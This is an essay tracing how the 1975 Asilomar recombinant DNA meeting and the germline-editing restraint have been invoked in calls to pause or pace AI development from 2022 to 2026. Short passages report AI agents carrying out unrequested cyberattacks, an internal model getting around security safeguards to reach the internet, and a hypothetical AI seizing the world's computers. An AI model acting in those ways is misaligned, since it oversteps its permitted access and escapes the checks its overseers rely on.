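# Calls for an "Asilomar for AI" in journalism and commentary since 2023

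## The 1975 Asilomar meeting, the limits on editing human embryos, and the 2023 pause letter

An "Asilomar for AI" is a proposal that developers of artificial intelligence should do what molecular biologists did in the mid-1970s, when they put off some of their own experiments because of possible dangers and then met to agree on safety rules. The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms, and the meeting took place at the Asilomar Conference Center in Pacific Grove, California. Journalists and campaigners took up the comparison after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and again after the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling for AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Some also cite a newer case from biology, the worldwide restraint on making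 babies from gene-edited embryos.

"Asilomar" can mean three things in this debate. The first is the temporary halt to certain experiments that scientists agreed to in July 1974. The second is the meeting of February 1975, which ended most of that halt and put safety rules in its place. The third is the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute issued after a 2017 conference at the same site and which did not halt any research. A writer who calls for an "Asilomar for AI" might therefore want a halt, a conference or a code of conduct, and readers often have to read on to find out which.

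### Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1976

By the early 1970s biologists had enzymes that cut DNA at particular sequences. Some of these enzymes left "sticky ends" that could join to the cut ends of DNA from a very different organism. A researcher could splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small piece of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium, and the bacterium would copy the gene as it multiplied. By mid-1973 researchers in California had used this method to put frog DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*.

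Much of the worry was about the choice of bacterium, *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and trades genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson 2010) traces one early alarm to 1971, when the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put genes from SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that can turn human cells malignant in a culture dish. Microbiologists who heard of the plan urged Berg to drop it, and in early 1972 he did. Many people entering the field had trained as biochemists and did not know the routines that microbiologists use to avoid infecting themselves.

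In June 1973 scientists at a conference on nucleic acids decided to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, who formed a committee. Its answer was a letter with eleven signatures, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, which the journal *Science* printed on 26 July. The signers asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading:

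- building new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those strains did not already have;
- linking DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

They asked researchers only to weigh their plans carefully before joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, a much broader class of work. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to consider setting up an advisory committee, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

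The moratorium was thus narrower than its reputation. Even the National Library of Medicine, in *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, calls it a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, leaving out the limits that Berg's committee set. It also says that scientists "universally observed" the moratorium. That is hard to confirm because the letter came with no system of checks, but there are signs that people took it seriously. Peterson reports that a commercial supplier shipped its enzymes with a printed notice telling buyers not to use them for the deferred experiments, and that Britain's Medical Research Council in effect banned those experiments. The closest precedent Peterson could find was an April 1940 agreement among physicists to withhold results that might help the Axis powers build an atomic bomb, which limited publishing rather than experiments.

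The international meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg had also helped to organise an earlier meeting at Asilomar, on laboratory biohazards in general, in January 1973. Accounts of the 1975 attendance differ: the Congressional Research Service (1982) counted 150 "eminent scientists", *An Absolute Good?* (2025), in the history magazine Distillations, gives more than 140, and Peterson gives 153 people in all. The best authority is probably *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, which counts 155 participants: 83 from institutions in the United States, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. That leaves 134 people who were not press, a few of them lawyers, so 140 or 150 scientists is too many. Critics later faulted the organisers for inviting mainly people who were doing or planning the research, or who could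 help to judge its risks.

The biologists who met at Asilomar in February 1975 were deciding whether an existing pause in research "should end" and, if so, how the work could go on with minimal risk, according to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They concluded that most of it should go on. Anyone who cites the meeting as the start of the pause is therefore mistaken.

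Agreement came slowly because some participants feared that calling any experiment hazardous would turn the moratorium into a permanent ban, while others feared that governments would step in if scientists looked careless. Berg recalled long afterwards, in a passage Peterson quotes, that the turning point came when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting safety precautions to match, which meant participants no longer had to choose between allowing all experiments and allowing none.

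That idea became the core of the rules. They set four levels of containment, the measures that keep organisms from escaping, and matched each level to the estimated risk of the experiment. At the lowest level, a laboratory needed little more than lab coats, cotton-plugged pipettes, and a ban on eating and smoking. At the highest, staff would work behind air locks and under negative pressure, change clothes on the way in, shower on the way out, and filter or burn the exhaust air. The participants put even more weight on biological barriers, meaning bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They expected to revise the rules as knowledge improved.

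In 1974, Berg's committee had asked everyone to put off linking animal virus DNA to plasmids. The Asilomar participants allowed this work at the moderate level of containment, though much of it only with weakened bacteria and plasmids that were still under development. They kept genes for toxins on the list of experiments to defer and added two items: DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, and any experiment with more than ten litres of culture whose products might harm people, animals or plants. They voted on the draft by a show of hands, and Berg and colleagues record that an overwhelming majority backed the main recommendation.

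The Asilomar recommendations bound nobody until NIH, a funder, acted on them. According to Distillations, NIH's new advisory committee had adopted interim rules based on the Asilomar statement by the day after the meeting. NIH then spent sixteen months turning them into detailed guidelines, which it described as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. The National Library of Medicine dates the guidelines to July 1976, but the press release from NIH (1976) is dated 23 June. They applied to NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors. The Congressional Research Service notes that at first they bound nobody else, so privately funded companies could ignore them. But NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold the money. It loosened the rules within a few years, after experience persuaded researchers that the dangers were small. The moratorium in its original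 form had lasted seven months.

### Editing human embryos

Gene editing means changing DNA at a chosen point inside a living cell. It became much easier in the early 2010s with a method called CRISPR. Edits to a patient's blood cells stay with that patient, but an edit to an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, called germline editing, reaches every cell of the resulting child, who can pass it on. The restraint on germline editing has no single starting date or text.

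The best-known calls for restraint date from 2015. In March of that year, Edward Lanphier, head of the gene-editing company Sangamo BioSciences, and four co-authors wrote in the journal *Nature* to ask scientists not to modify human embryos, even for research. According to *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists*, a news report reprinted by Scientific American, they were partly trying to protect their own field, because they feared that an outcry over designer babies would also damage ordinary gene therapy. Other scientists objected that research on embryos might one day eliminate inherited diseases.

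The objectors largely won the point about research. In December 2015 the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped to organise the 1975 meeting, chaired the committee that wrote the closing statement, and Berg was also a member. The statement, which the National Academies published as *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), supported laboratory research on embryos provided that nobody used the edited cells to start a pregnancy. It called clinical use "irresponsible" until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate, and even then it supported going ahead only under regulatory oversight. The statement did not use the word "moratorium", and it recommended revisiting the question regularly.

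Three years later, He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, China, went ahead anyway. Twin girls were born from embryos in which he had edited CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The news broke in November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, where he was already on the programme. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge recall in *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community* that Baltimore told the audience there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". The summit's committee again called clinical use irresponsible, but thought it was time to define a path towards clinical trials. He Jiankui later served three years in prison (Foong, 2025, *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*).

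The so-called germline moratorium is therefore a mixture of professional disapproval and national law, and the law is the firmer part. *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, describes a 2020 survey of 106 countries. The survey found that 70 prohibited heritable editing outright and five more prohibited it with possible exceptions. The rest were silent or unclear, and none explicitly permitted it. The Center campaigns on the issue, and its staff co-wrote the study. The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024) adds that most EU countries have ratified the Oviedo Convention, a treaty that forbids the practice, and that Germany, Canada and Australia have their own bans. Many of these rules predate the summits and the CRISPR babies. A 2014 review of 39 countries had already found laws or guidelines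 against germline editing in 29.

Scientists have continued to call for a formal global moratorium, which suggests that none exists. In 2019, MIT Technology Review reported that several leading figures in gene editing had proposed a voluntary moratorium and suggested that it last five years. In May 2025, three professional bodies asked for ten years in the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). Baltimore and Lovell-Badge knew of no further attempt to make edited babies after He's, but they were "reluctant to credit the summit statements", which they had helped write, "for this restraint".

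The restraint is also under commercial pressure. Undark (2026) described three startups that hoped to edit embryos for pregnancies, one of which, Manhattan Genomics, shut down in March 2026. By September its co-founder Cathy Tie was running another company, Origin Genomics. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that the new company is trying to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

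### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had used the Asilomar name years before its 2023 pause letter. In January 2017 it brought AI researchers and others to the conference centre where the 1975 meeting was held. The 2017 meeting produced 23 short principles on research, ethics and long-term risk, all of which researchers could endorse without changing their immediate plans. One principle, which the Institute quoted again in 2023, is that advanced AI "should be planned for and managed with commensurate care and resources".

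The pause letter, dated 22 March 2023, was much more specific. The Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs to pause immediately, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium, which the biologists' 1974 letter had not demanded. The signatories did not want to stop AI development in general, and they encouraged work to make existing systems safer and more accurate. However, they did not say how to measure whether a system was "more powerful", so each lab would have had to judge for itself whether the pause covered a planned system. Berg's committee, by contrast, had identified the experiments in its letter by the kind of DNA they used.

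During the six months, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Developers were also to work with policymakers on new regulators, the tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks for AI-made content, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. The letter corresponds to the biologists' letter of July 1974, and writing the protocols would have corresponded to the Asilomar meeting. But the Institute set a stricter condition for resuming work. The protocols were to make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", whereas the biologists had resumed work accepting that containment could reduce the danger without eliminating it.

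By 5 May 2023 the Institute had counted 27,565 signatures. The prominent names included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a few research scientists at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and the head of the AI company Stability AI, but nobody from OpenAI.

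## How the comparison spread in the press, from 2022 to 2026

Some writers cite the biologists' example as proof that people have restrained a valuable technology before, so restraining AI is not a hopeless idea. Others treat it as a model, arguing that AI developers should take the same steps as the biologists and that those steps would work. This second claim is much harder to defend. The Future of Life Institute moved from the first claim to the second within nine days.

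### Katja Grace's essay and the Vox article

The chain of quotation starts with *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), published on 22 December 2022, about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, wrote it for people who feared that AI might destroy humanity but dismissed the idea of slowing it down. She went through their reasons, such as the fear of losing an arms race to less careful developers and the difficulty of coordinating the whole world. She sensed behind these reasons an assumption that slowing any technology would be a "radical and unheard-of move".

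Grace answers with a list of technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics, even though she guesses they have substantial economic value. The list includes nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering and a strep A vaccine, for which the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. Under genetics, she says early recombinant DNA researchers organised a moratorium and then ongoing guidelines, and she cites the Asilomar conference. Under human reproduction, she lists cloning and the genetic manipulation of humans, which countries barely pursue even though she thinks it would make them more competitive.

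Grace offered all this to show what was possible. She concluded that people make real choices about technology, despite economic forces that are "feebler than commonly thought". She had no strong view on whether anyone should slow AI, though her first guess was "probably".

The recombinant DNA moratorium is the weaker of Grace's two biological examples. It shows that researchers can stop for a while, but it was too narrow and too short to hold the technology back. Germline editing fits her list better, because the restraint has lasted much longer and has continued despite a notorious breach. But she overstated the case when she wrote that countries avoid it "without explicit coordination", given the Oviedo Convention.

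Later in the essay, Grace returns to Asilomar as a model. She suggests that one way for labs to slow down is to agree in advance on precautions for "well-defined future situations, Asilomar Conference style". They might vet an experiment more closely, change it, or stop a line of inquiry. Here she draws on the graded rules of 1975 rather than the halt of 1974. Grace also wrote a long case study of the conference, with sections on commercial involvement and on the risk that legislators would take control.

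Vox brought the list to a much larger audience on 20 March 2023, two days before the date on the pause letter. In *The case for slowing down AI*, Sigal Samuel answered three objections to a slowdown. The first was that technological progress is inevitable and trying to slow it is futile. Samuel called this a myth that the tech industry tells itself and quoted Grace's counterexamples, including Asilomar and the genetic manipulation of humans. This is the clearest instance of one writer taking the comparison from another.

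Grace listed genetically modified foods, gene drives and the recombinant DNA moratorium as separate items, but Vox ran them together in a sentence that makes little sense. Samuel also ended the quotation about human genetic manipulation just before Grace's remark about the CRISPR babies in China, so Vox readers read about the restraint but not its best-known failure.

Samuel conceded that biomedicine has built-in restraints, such as research review boards and the maxim "first, do no harm", while the tech world has a slogan about moving fast and breaking things. Rather than recommend the biologists' methods, Samuel proposed changing the incentives that can make building AI feel "as inevitable as, say, gravity". Samuel suggested stigmatizing reckless work and providing public computing power for academics, who have no product to rush out. Another suggestion was Grace's idea that journals could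 certify a result without publishing the details. Samuel gave a precedent for that idea from physics, Leo Szilard's attempt in the late 1930s to keep research on nuclear fission away from Germany.

Asilomar was a small part of Sigal Samuel's long article, and early notices focused on other points. HOLO's *Safety First! Sigal Samuel Argues for Slowing Down the AI Arms Race* (2023) quoted her comparison with "flattening the curve" of a pandemic. CSET, the Georgetown University centre where one of her interviewees worked, highlighted her doubts about the idea of an AI race with China.

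### The pause letter's footnote and the FAQ

Near the end of the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute wrote that society had "hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects" and added, "We can do so here." The precedents, listed in a footnote, are human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research (which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities, often to study them) and eugenics. The word "Asilomar" appears in the letter only in the name of the 2017 AI Principles.

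The footnote's examples give uneven support to the claim that a pause is possible. Eugenics was a programme for deciding who should have children, not a technology, and governments practised it for decades before giving it up. Dozens of countries have open-ended bans on germline editing, whereas the Institute wanted a six-month pause. It left out the recombinant DNA moratorium, the closest match for what it was asking AI labs to do. Grace and Samuel also mention human genetic modification, but the Institute's notes cite neither, so the overlap does not show that it took the example from them.

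The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments*, dated 31 March 2023, cited the 1975 Asilomar Conference as a precedent for the pause. Scientists had halted recombinant DNA experiments, the institute wrote, and the conference allowed experts to prohibit some of them and design safety rules for the rest, "leading to huge progress in biotechnology". It argued that stepping back can create trust between scientists and society, and so "subsequently accelerate progress".

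This claim goes much further than the footnote's. Answering the question required only a precedent, but the Institute presented a model and promised that the people who paused would end up going faster. It gave no evidence that biotechnology grew because of the rules. The industry might have grown as fast or faster without them, and NIH's decision to relax them may have helped. The FAQ also misdates the halt slightly, placing it in "the 60's and 70's", although biologists did not have the technique until the early 1970s. The Institute describes the FAQ as a live document, so the wording may have changed since 2023.

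The Institute also suggested in the FAQ that "more powerful than GPT-4" could be measured by the total computation used in a training run. It said a pause could apply above some threshold but gave no figure. It thought the labs would like a pause but that competitive pressure might be stopping them. In 2026 many lab employees confirmed the point about pressure.

Many people argued for an AI slowdown at this time without citing the precedent from biology. One was Kelsey Piper, who wrote about AI for Vox. Samuel's article links to Piper (2022), *AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they're creating*, but that piece came out on 28 November 2022, more than three weeks before Grace's essay, so it did not draw on the essay. After the pause letter, Piper set out her own position in *Is it time for a pause?* (2023), on a site called Planned Obsolescence. She said that she would slow AI development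 immediately and slow it further later on, with a full pause before anyone trained a model able to "obsolete humans entirely". She was unsure whether a six-month pause at that moment would do much good. She wanted more time because models had finally become good enough for useful experiments on how they work and when they deceive people. Her reasoning does not involve Asilomar, so there is no basis here for counting her among the writers who spread the comparison.

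### Quartz, the Los Angeles Times and the Harvard International Review

Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics*, written some time after 1 May 2023, opens with the pause letter, notes that the letter cites the Asilomar AI Principles, and explains that the organisers of the 2017 meeting chose the site for its history as the venue of the 1975 conference. The article does not mention Grace, Vox or the FAQ. The comparison thus reached the press by at least two routes, Grace's list and the name the Institute had given its principles six years earlier.

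Quartz presented the biologists' meeting as a model almost without reservation. It wrote that the 2017 conference had produced only principles, and that AI now needed an industry-wide agreement on which kinds of research are hazardous and how to limit them. It ended by calling the biotechnology industry's record "a model to which the AI field could well aspire". Much of its evidence came from Berg, who judged the biologists' guidelines "remarkably effective". Quartz added that a Google search had turned up no headlines expressing concern about splicing DNA. This is weak evidence that the rules worked, because accidents would also be absent if the experiments had never been very dangerous.

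Quartz recommended the Asilomar model but pointed to one large difference. Most of the biologists worked in public institutions and could meet and speak openly, whereas most AI scientists work for private companies.

Michael Rogers, who covered the 1975 meeting as a journalist, compares the letters of 1974 and 2023 in *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI* (Rogers, 2023), an opinion piece that first ran in the Los Angeles Times on 25 June. He was struck by how quickly public debate moved beyond the concerns in each letter. Berg's committee had worried mainly about creating new diseases by accident. Before long people were talking about viruses that would kill a single racial group and intelligence enhancement for the unborn children of the rich, and the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was warning of "monsters". Rogers saw the same thing happening after the 2023 pause letter, with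 talk of total surveillance, accidental nuclear war and mass unemployment.

He recalled how much the scientists feared Congress. This gives some support to the Institute's point about trust, since rules that reassured politicians could have kept the field open. It does not show that the pause sped up the field.

Rogers thought that the biologists' rules had "worked well enough" but that AI was a more complicated problem. Hundreds of companies were doing the research, existing laws covered many of the fears, and politicians would probably write any new rules. He cited the European Union's AI Act, then a draft. The lesson he drew was that there was probably time, not that AI developers could stop or should copy the biologists. Genetics had proved much more complicated than anyone expected in the 1970s, and he predicted that AI would too, because wiping out humanity would take a machine with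 self-awareness, "in short, consciousness".

This is the least convincing use of the history. Three months earlier, Samuel had described how a system might do enormous harm without any such thing. If told to count the atoms in the universe, it could seize all the world's computers to do the job better. Rogers also attributed the phrase "AI extinction event" to the pause letter, which does not contain it. The Institute did use alarming language, asking whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

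The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* seems to date from 2024, since it says that Elon Musk's AI company launched the previous year. It calls the recombinant DNA episode "a useful historical precedent" and, like Quartz, credits the conference with showing that oversight and innovation can go together. But it is more skeptical of the scientists' motives, since they were partly trying to keep the government away, and it concludes that AI needs strong public regulation as well as cooperation among rival developers. It also disagrees with the Institute about a pause, using the history of the recombinant DNA moratorium to argue for milder "speed bumps" and saying that a complete pause is not the only workable answer.

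The Review states, exactly as Quartz had, that the 1975 guidelines "spread in a way that welcomed oversight", and several other sentences are nearly the same. This suggests direct borrowing or a shared source, though the Review does not mention Quartz in its text. The ending reworks lines about enjoying a long "AI summer" from the pause letter, which the Review does quote elsewhere. The history had also become vaguer. The Review says recombinant DNA technology became prominent in the 1950s and 1960s, before it existed, and describes the moratorium as one on recombinant DNA research in general.

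### The revival of 2026

The next calls came from inside the AI companies. On 28 July, Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The number of signatories later reached 1,171, and they include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

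In one respect, the AI employees' statement is closer to the biologists' letter of 1974 than the 2023 letter was, because so many of its signatories do the work in question. But unlike Berg and his co-signers, who announced that they would put off certain experiments, the AI employees promised no delay of their own. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Their statement names no precedent. In comments published beside it, two signatories drew comparisons from nuclear physics rather than biology. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway chain reaction, and Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI to splitting the atom.

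In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Rogers, by contrast, had hoped that unexpected complexity would buy time. Amodei's second reason for pacing AI development was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

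He distinguished this from a moratorium, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training". By late November, in a follow-up essay, he was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quoted and disputed that essay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland wanted AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious about a deal.

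Amodei also thought that the pause idea had "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. He thought studying the dangers of such weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Piper had said nearly the opposite in 2023, and Grace had told Samuel that there was already plenty of research to do on what was happening inside the models. This dispute matters to the comparison with biology because the scientists who stopped in 1974 had work to do during the pause. They had to estimate the hazards and work out how to contain them, and a pause without similar work would not really follow their example.

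Amodei cited the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks as a precedent for his evaluators. Anthropic pointed to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in another of its 2026 proposals, which the Council on Foreign Relations analysed, but admitted that such regimes took decades to build. These examples appeal because both involve inspectors, which the biologists' moratorium did not have.

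Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Dave Karpf did not want the industry to police itself, especially under the direction of a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He agreed that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. Grace had defended that view by listing technologies that had been restrained, whereas Karpf argued that regulation can change what companies find profitable.

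Public radio returned to the history of science on 23 October 2026, when *Here & Now*, a programme from NPR and the Boston station WBUR, ran a segment on what AI could learn from a past research pause. The Arkansas station KASU carried it as *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research* (2026), with a summary connecting it to calls by leaders of the AI race for a slowdown. The headline does not name the pause, though the biologists' moratorium is the obvious candidate. Presenting the pause as a lesson for AI is closer to Quartz's model than to the modest point Grace made with the same history four years earlier.

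## Could AI companies stop as the biologists did?

The argument that AI companies could pause because biologists once did has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Biologists observed the pause of 1974.
2. The pause did good at little cost.
3. AI resembles recombinant DNA research in the respects that made the pause work.
4. Therefore a pause could work for AI.

A writer who only wants to show that restraint is possible needs little beyond the first line of the argument, but one who offers the biologists as a model, as Quartz did, needs all of it. Most of the argument's problems are in the claim that the two cases are alike.

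### Did the pause hold, and did it do any good?

Katja Grace studied the episode seven years before her essay on slowing AI. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concluded that scientists universally heeded the moratorium even though some disagreed with it. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Grace's notes quote a 2004 recollection by Paul Berg, who had a stake in the answer, that the moratorium was "universally observed". The National Library of Medicine uses the same words but may have taken them from Berg.

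A later case shows how easily a breach of the pause could have stayed hidden. In early 1977, after the NIH guidelines had taken effect, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat insulin DNA using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that they discovered their mistake on 4 February, went on working with the clones and eventually destroyed them. The university investigated only after rumours spread. Since this happened under written rules backed by a funder, nobody can be sure that all scientists kept to the seven-month pause in 1974 and 1975, when there were no checks at all.

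Josh Thorsteinson, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the pause did not stop gene splicing in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. Thorsteinson gives no source, but a letter in *Science* was always unlikely to bind a secret weapons programme. All or very nearly all of the scientists who worked in the open probably complied.

The benefits are harder to establish. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) credits the moratorium and the rules that followed with decades of research "without a single documented public health incident". But Berg and Maxine Singer, another organiser of the meeting, wrote in 1995 that the "overwhelming assessment" by then was that the people who had seen no risk were right. Grace also judged that the precautions probably prevented no harm, because the dangers were almost non-existent.

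The biologists' precautions may not have helped much if the dangers had been real. Even precautions that everyone follows might do little against the kind of catastrophe that worries people who want to pause AI. Grace imagines dangerous organisms escaping from a laboratory about once a month, and elaborate precautions that halve the chance. If the organisms cause stomach aches, the precautions have halved the problem. If the first escape destroys civilisation, they have delayed this by about a month. The weakened bacteria were also hardier than their designers believed.

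The biologists gained better laboratory habits and, in Berg's view, public trust, and they avoided federal legislation. Their pause delayed a few lines of research by a few months, a small loss that would have been reasonable as a precaution.

A sceptic can argue from the same history that the biologists stopped for a danger that did not exist. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, argues similarly against the 2023 pause letter, but uses other failed alarms, such as predictions of mass famine in the 1970s. Bailey thinks the letter's demand that developers be confident of good effects before they build anything would require nearly perfect foresight. Grace had already answered part of this by arguing that a small chance of a very large disaster can justify caution, so a false alarm does not show that the caution was foolish. That seems right, but it justifies a seven-month pause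 much more easily than one with no end date.

### How alike are the two cases?

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree | A small research community, mostly in the United States | A handful of leading developers in the United States, with Chinese developers close behind |
| Commercial stakes | Low but rising: Stanford applied for a patent in November 1974, and Genentech followed in 1976 | Very high: companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year |
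| How concrete the hazard is | Specific experiments that laboratories could already do, with unknown odds of harm | Some failures on record, such as models evading security controls; the worst outcomes are still forecasts |
| How others would notice a breach | Gossip and published papers | Leaks, and outside evaluators where companies admit them |
| What would end the pause | A conference planned for early 1975 | No agreed condition |

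Critics usually start with the size of the field. Thorsteinson contrasts the small field of 1975 with an AI research community that is "massive and globally dispersed". Grace reports that the astronomer Martin Rees also suspected that the small size of the biologists' field had made a voluntary consensus easier. *Human Possibilities* (2026), a newsletter essay on embryo editing, adds that the people who could have broken the agreement were the ones who wrote it.

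The reply is that a pause on training the most powerful models would have to bind only the companies that can pay for such training, not every AI researcher, and there are far fewer of those companies than there were scientists at Asilomar. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues rely on this in their proposal for an agreement, led by the United States and China, to limit the scale of training. The reply is a good one, but it covers only the companies at the very front. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". Amodei also puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months, so a pause by the American leaders alone would use up their lead within about a year.

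Greenbaum (2026), in *Scientific slop*, proposes the rule that restraint succeeds only where a substitute for the technology exists, where competitors gain little by defecting, or where regulators can control a chokepoint. He thinks AI meets none of these conditions. But he is writing about scientists using AI in their research, which has no chokepoint because anyone with a laptop can do it. Training a frontier model, however, takes huge quantities of specialised chips in data centres that are hard to hide. By Greenbaum's rule, then, pausing training is more feasible than pausing use.

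Commerce is a more serious difference than numbers. Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that by 2025 AI had become the core business strategy of many of the world's largest companies. Berg, who raised the question in *Nature* in 2008, doubted that a meeting like Asilomar would work in every later dispute. Grace's case study, which draws on an interview with him, gives some of his reasons. He thought the method suited disagreements about scientific risk but not disagreements about values, such as those over stem-cell research. He also thought that publicly funded scientists should find common cause with the public before commercial interests arrived. He was talking about biology, but for AI that time has plainly passed.

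Still, companies followed the biologists' rules better than people had feared. Grace reports that they followed the NIH guidelines more rigorously than most academic laboratories did, although they didn't have to. They had more money for safety, and good reasons to comply. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the Boston biotechnology industry, found that firms and their backers welcomed local regulation because it was predictable, while academics resented it.

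A company can keep working under safety rules but not under a pause. It may also work around a rule, as Genentech did. Experiments with human insulin DNA required the highest level of containment, so the company's co-founder Herbert Boyer commissioned chemists to build an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines did not cover. This was legal and probably very safe. An AI company under a pause on large training runs would have a similar reason to use its computers for work that the pause still allowed.

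The hazard from AI is more concrete than it was in 2015, which makes the comparison with recombinant DNA closer on this point. Grace thought in 2015 that this was the biggest difference between the two cases. The biologists were dealing with experiments already under way in their labs, whereas people worried about AI were preparing for events more than fifteen years away, and few eminent AI researchers had joined them. Neither of those things is true of AI now. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in September 2026 OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal one got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Chief scientists and a chief executive signed the July 2026 call to pace AI.

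Thorsteinson notes that the biologists expected to resume work after their conference, whereas an effective AI pause would probably have to be much longer, with no set end date. Lifland agrees about the length and thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. People will accept many restrictions for seven months that they would not accept for ten years. This difference seems to me as large as the difference in money, and the articles that recommend the biologists' example hardly mention it.

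### A worked example with two firms

Suppose two AI firms each choose whether to pause or race. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the firm.

| | Firm B pauses | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Firm A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. A does better by racing either way, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by pausing. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each party does better by not holding back even though all would be better off if everyone did.

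If a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on any firm that races, A gets 2 from racing when B pauses and 0 when B races, compared with 3 and 1 from pausing, so both firms pause. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if the regulator always caught firms that raced. If it catches only one in four, a penalty of 2 lowers a racing firm's payoff by 0.5 on average, and racing is again the better choice. The penalty would then have to be above 4.

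Berg's laboratory once paused alone, when he dropped the SV40 experiment that his student Janet Mertz was to have done. In 1973 another of his students, John Morrow, did the frog DNA experiment with Boyer and Stanley Cohen without Berg's knowledge. Yi writes that Berg's group lost its priority in gene cloning as a result, and Boyer and Cohen became the legal inventors of the technique.

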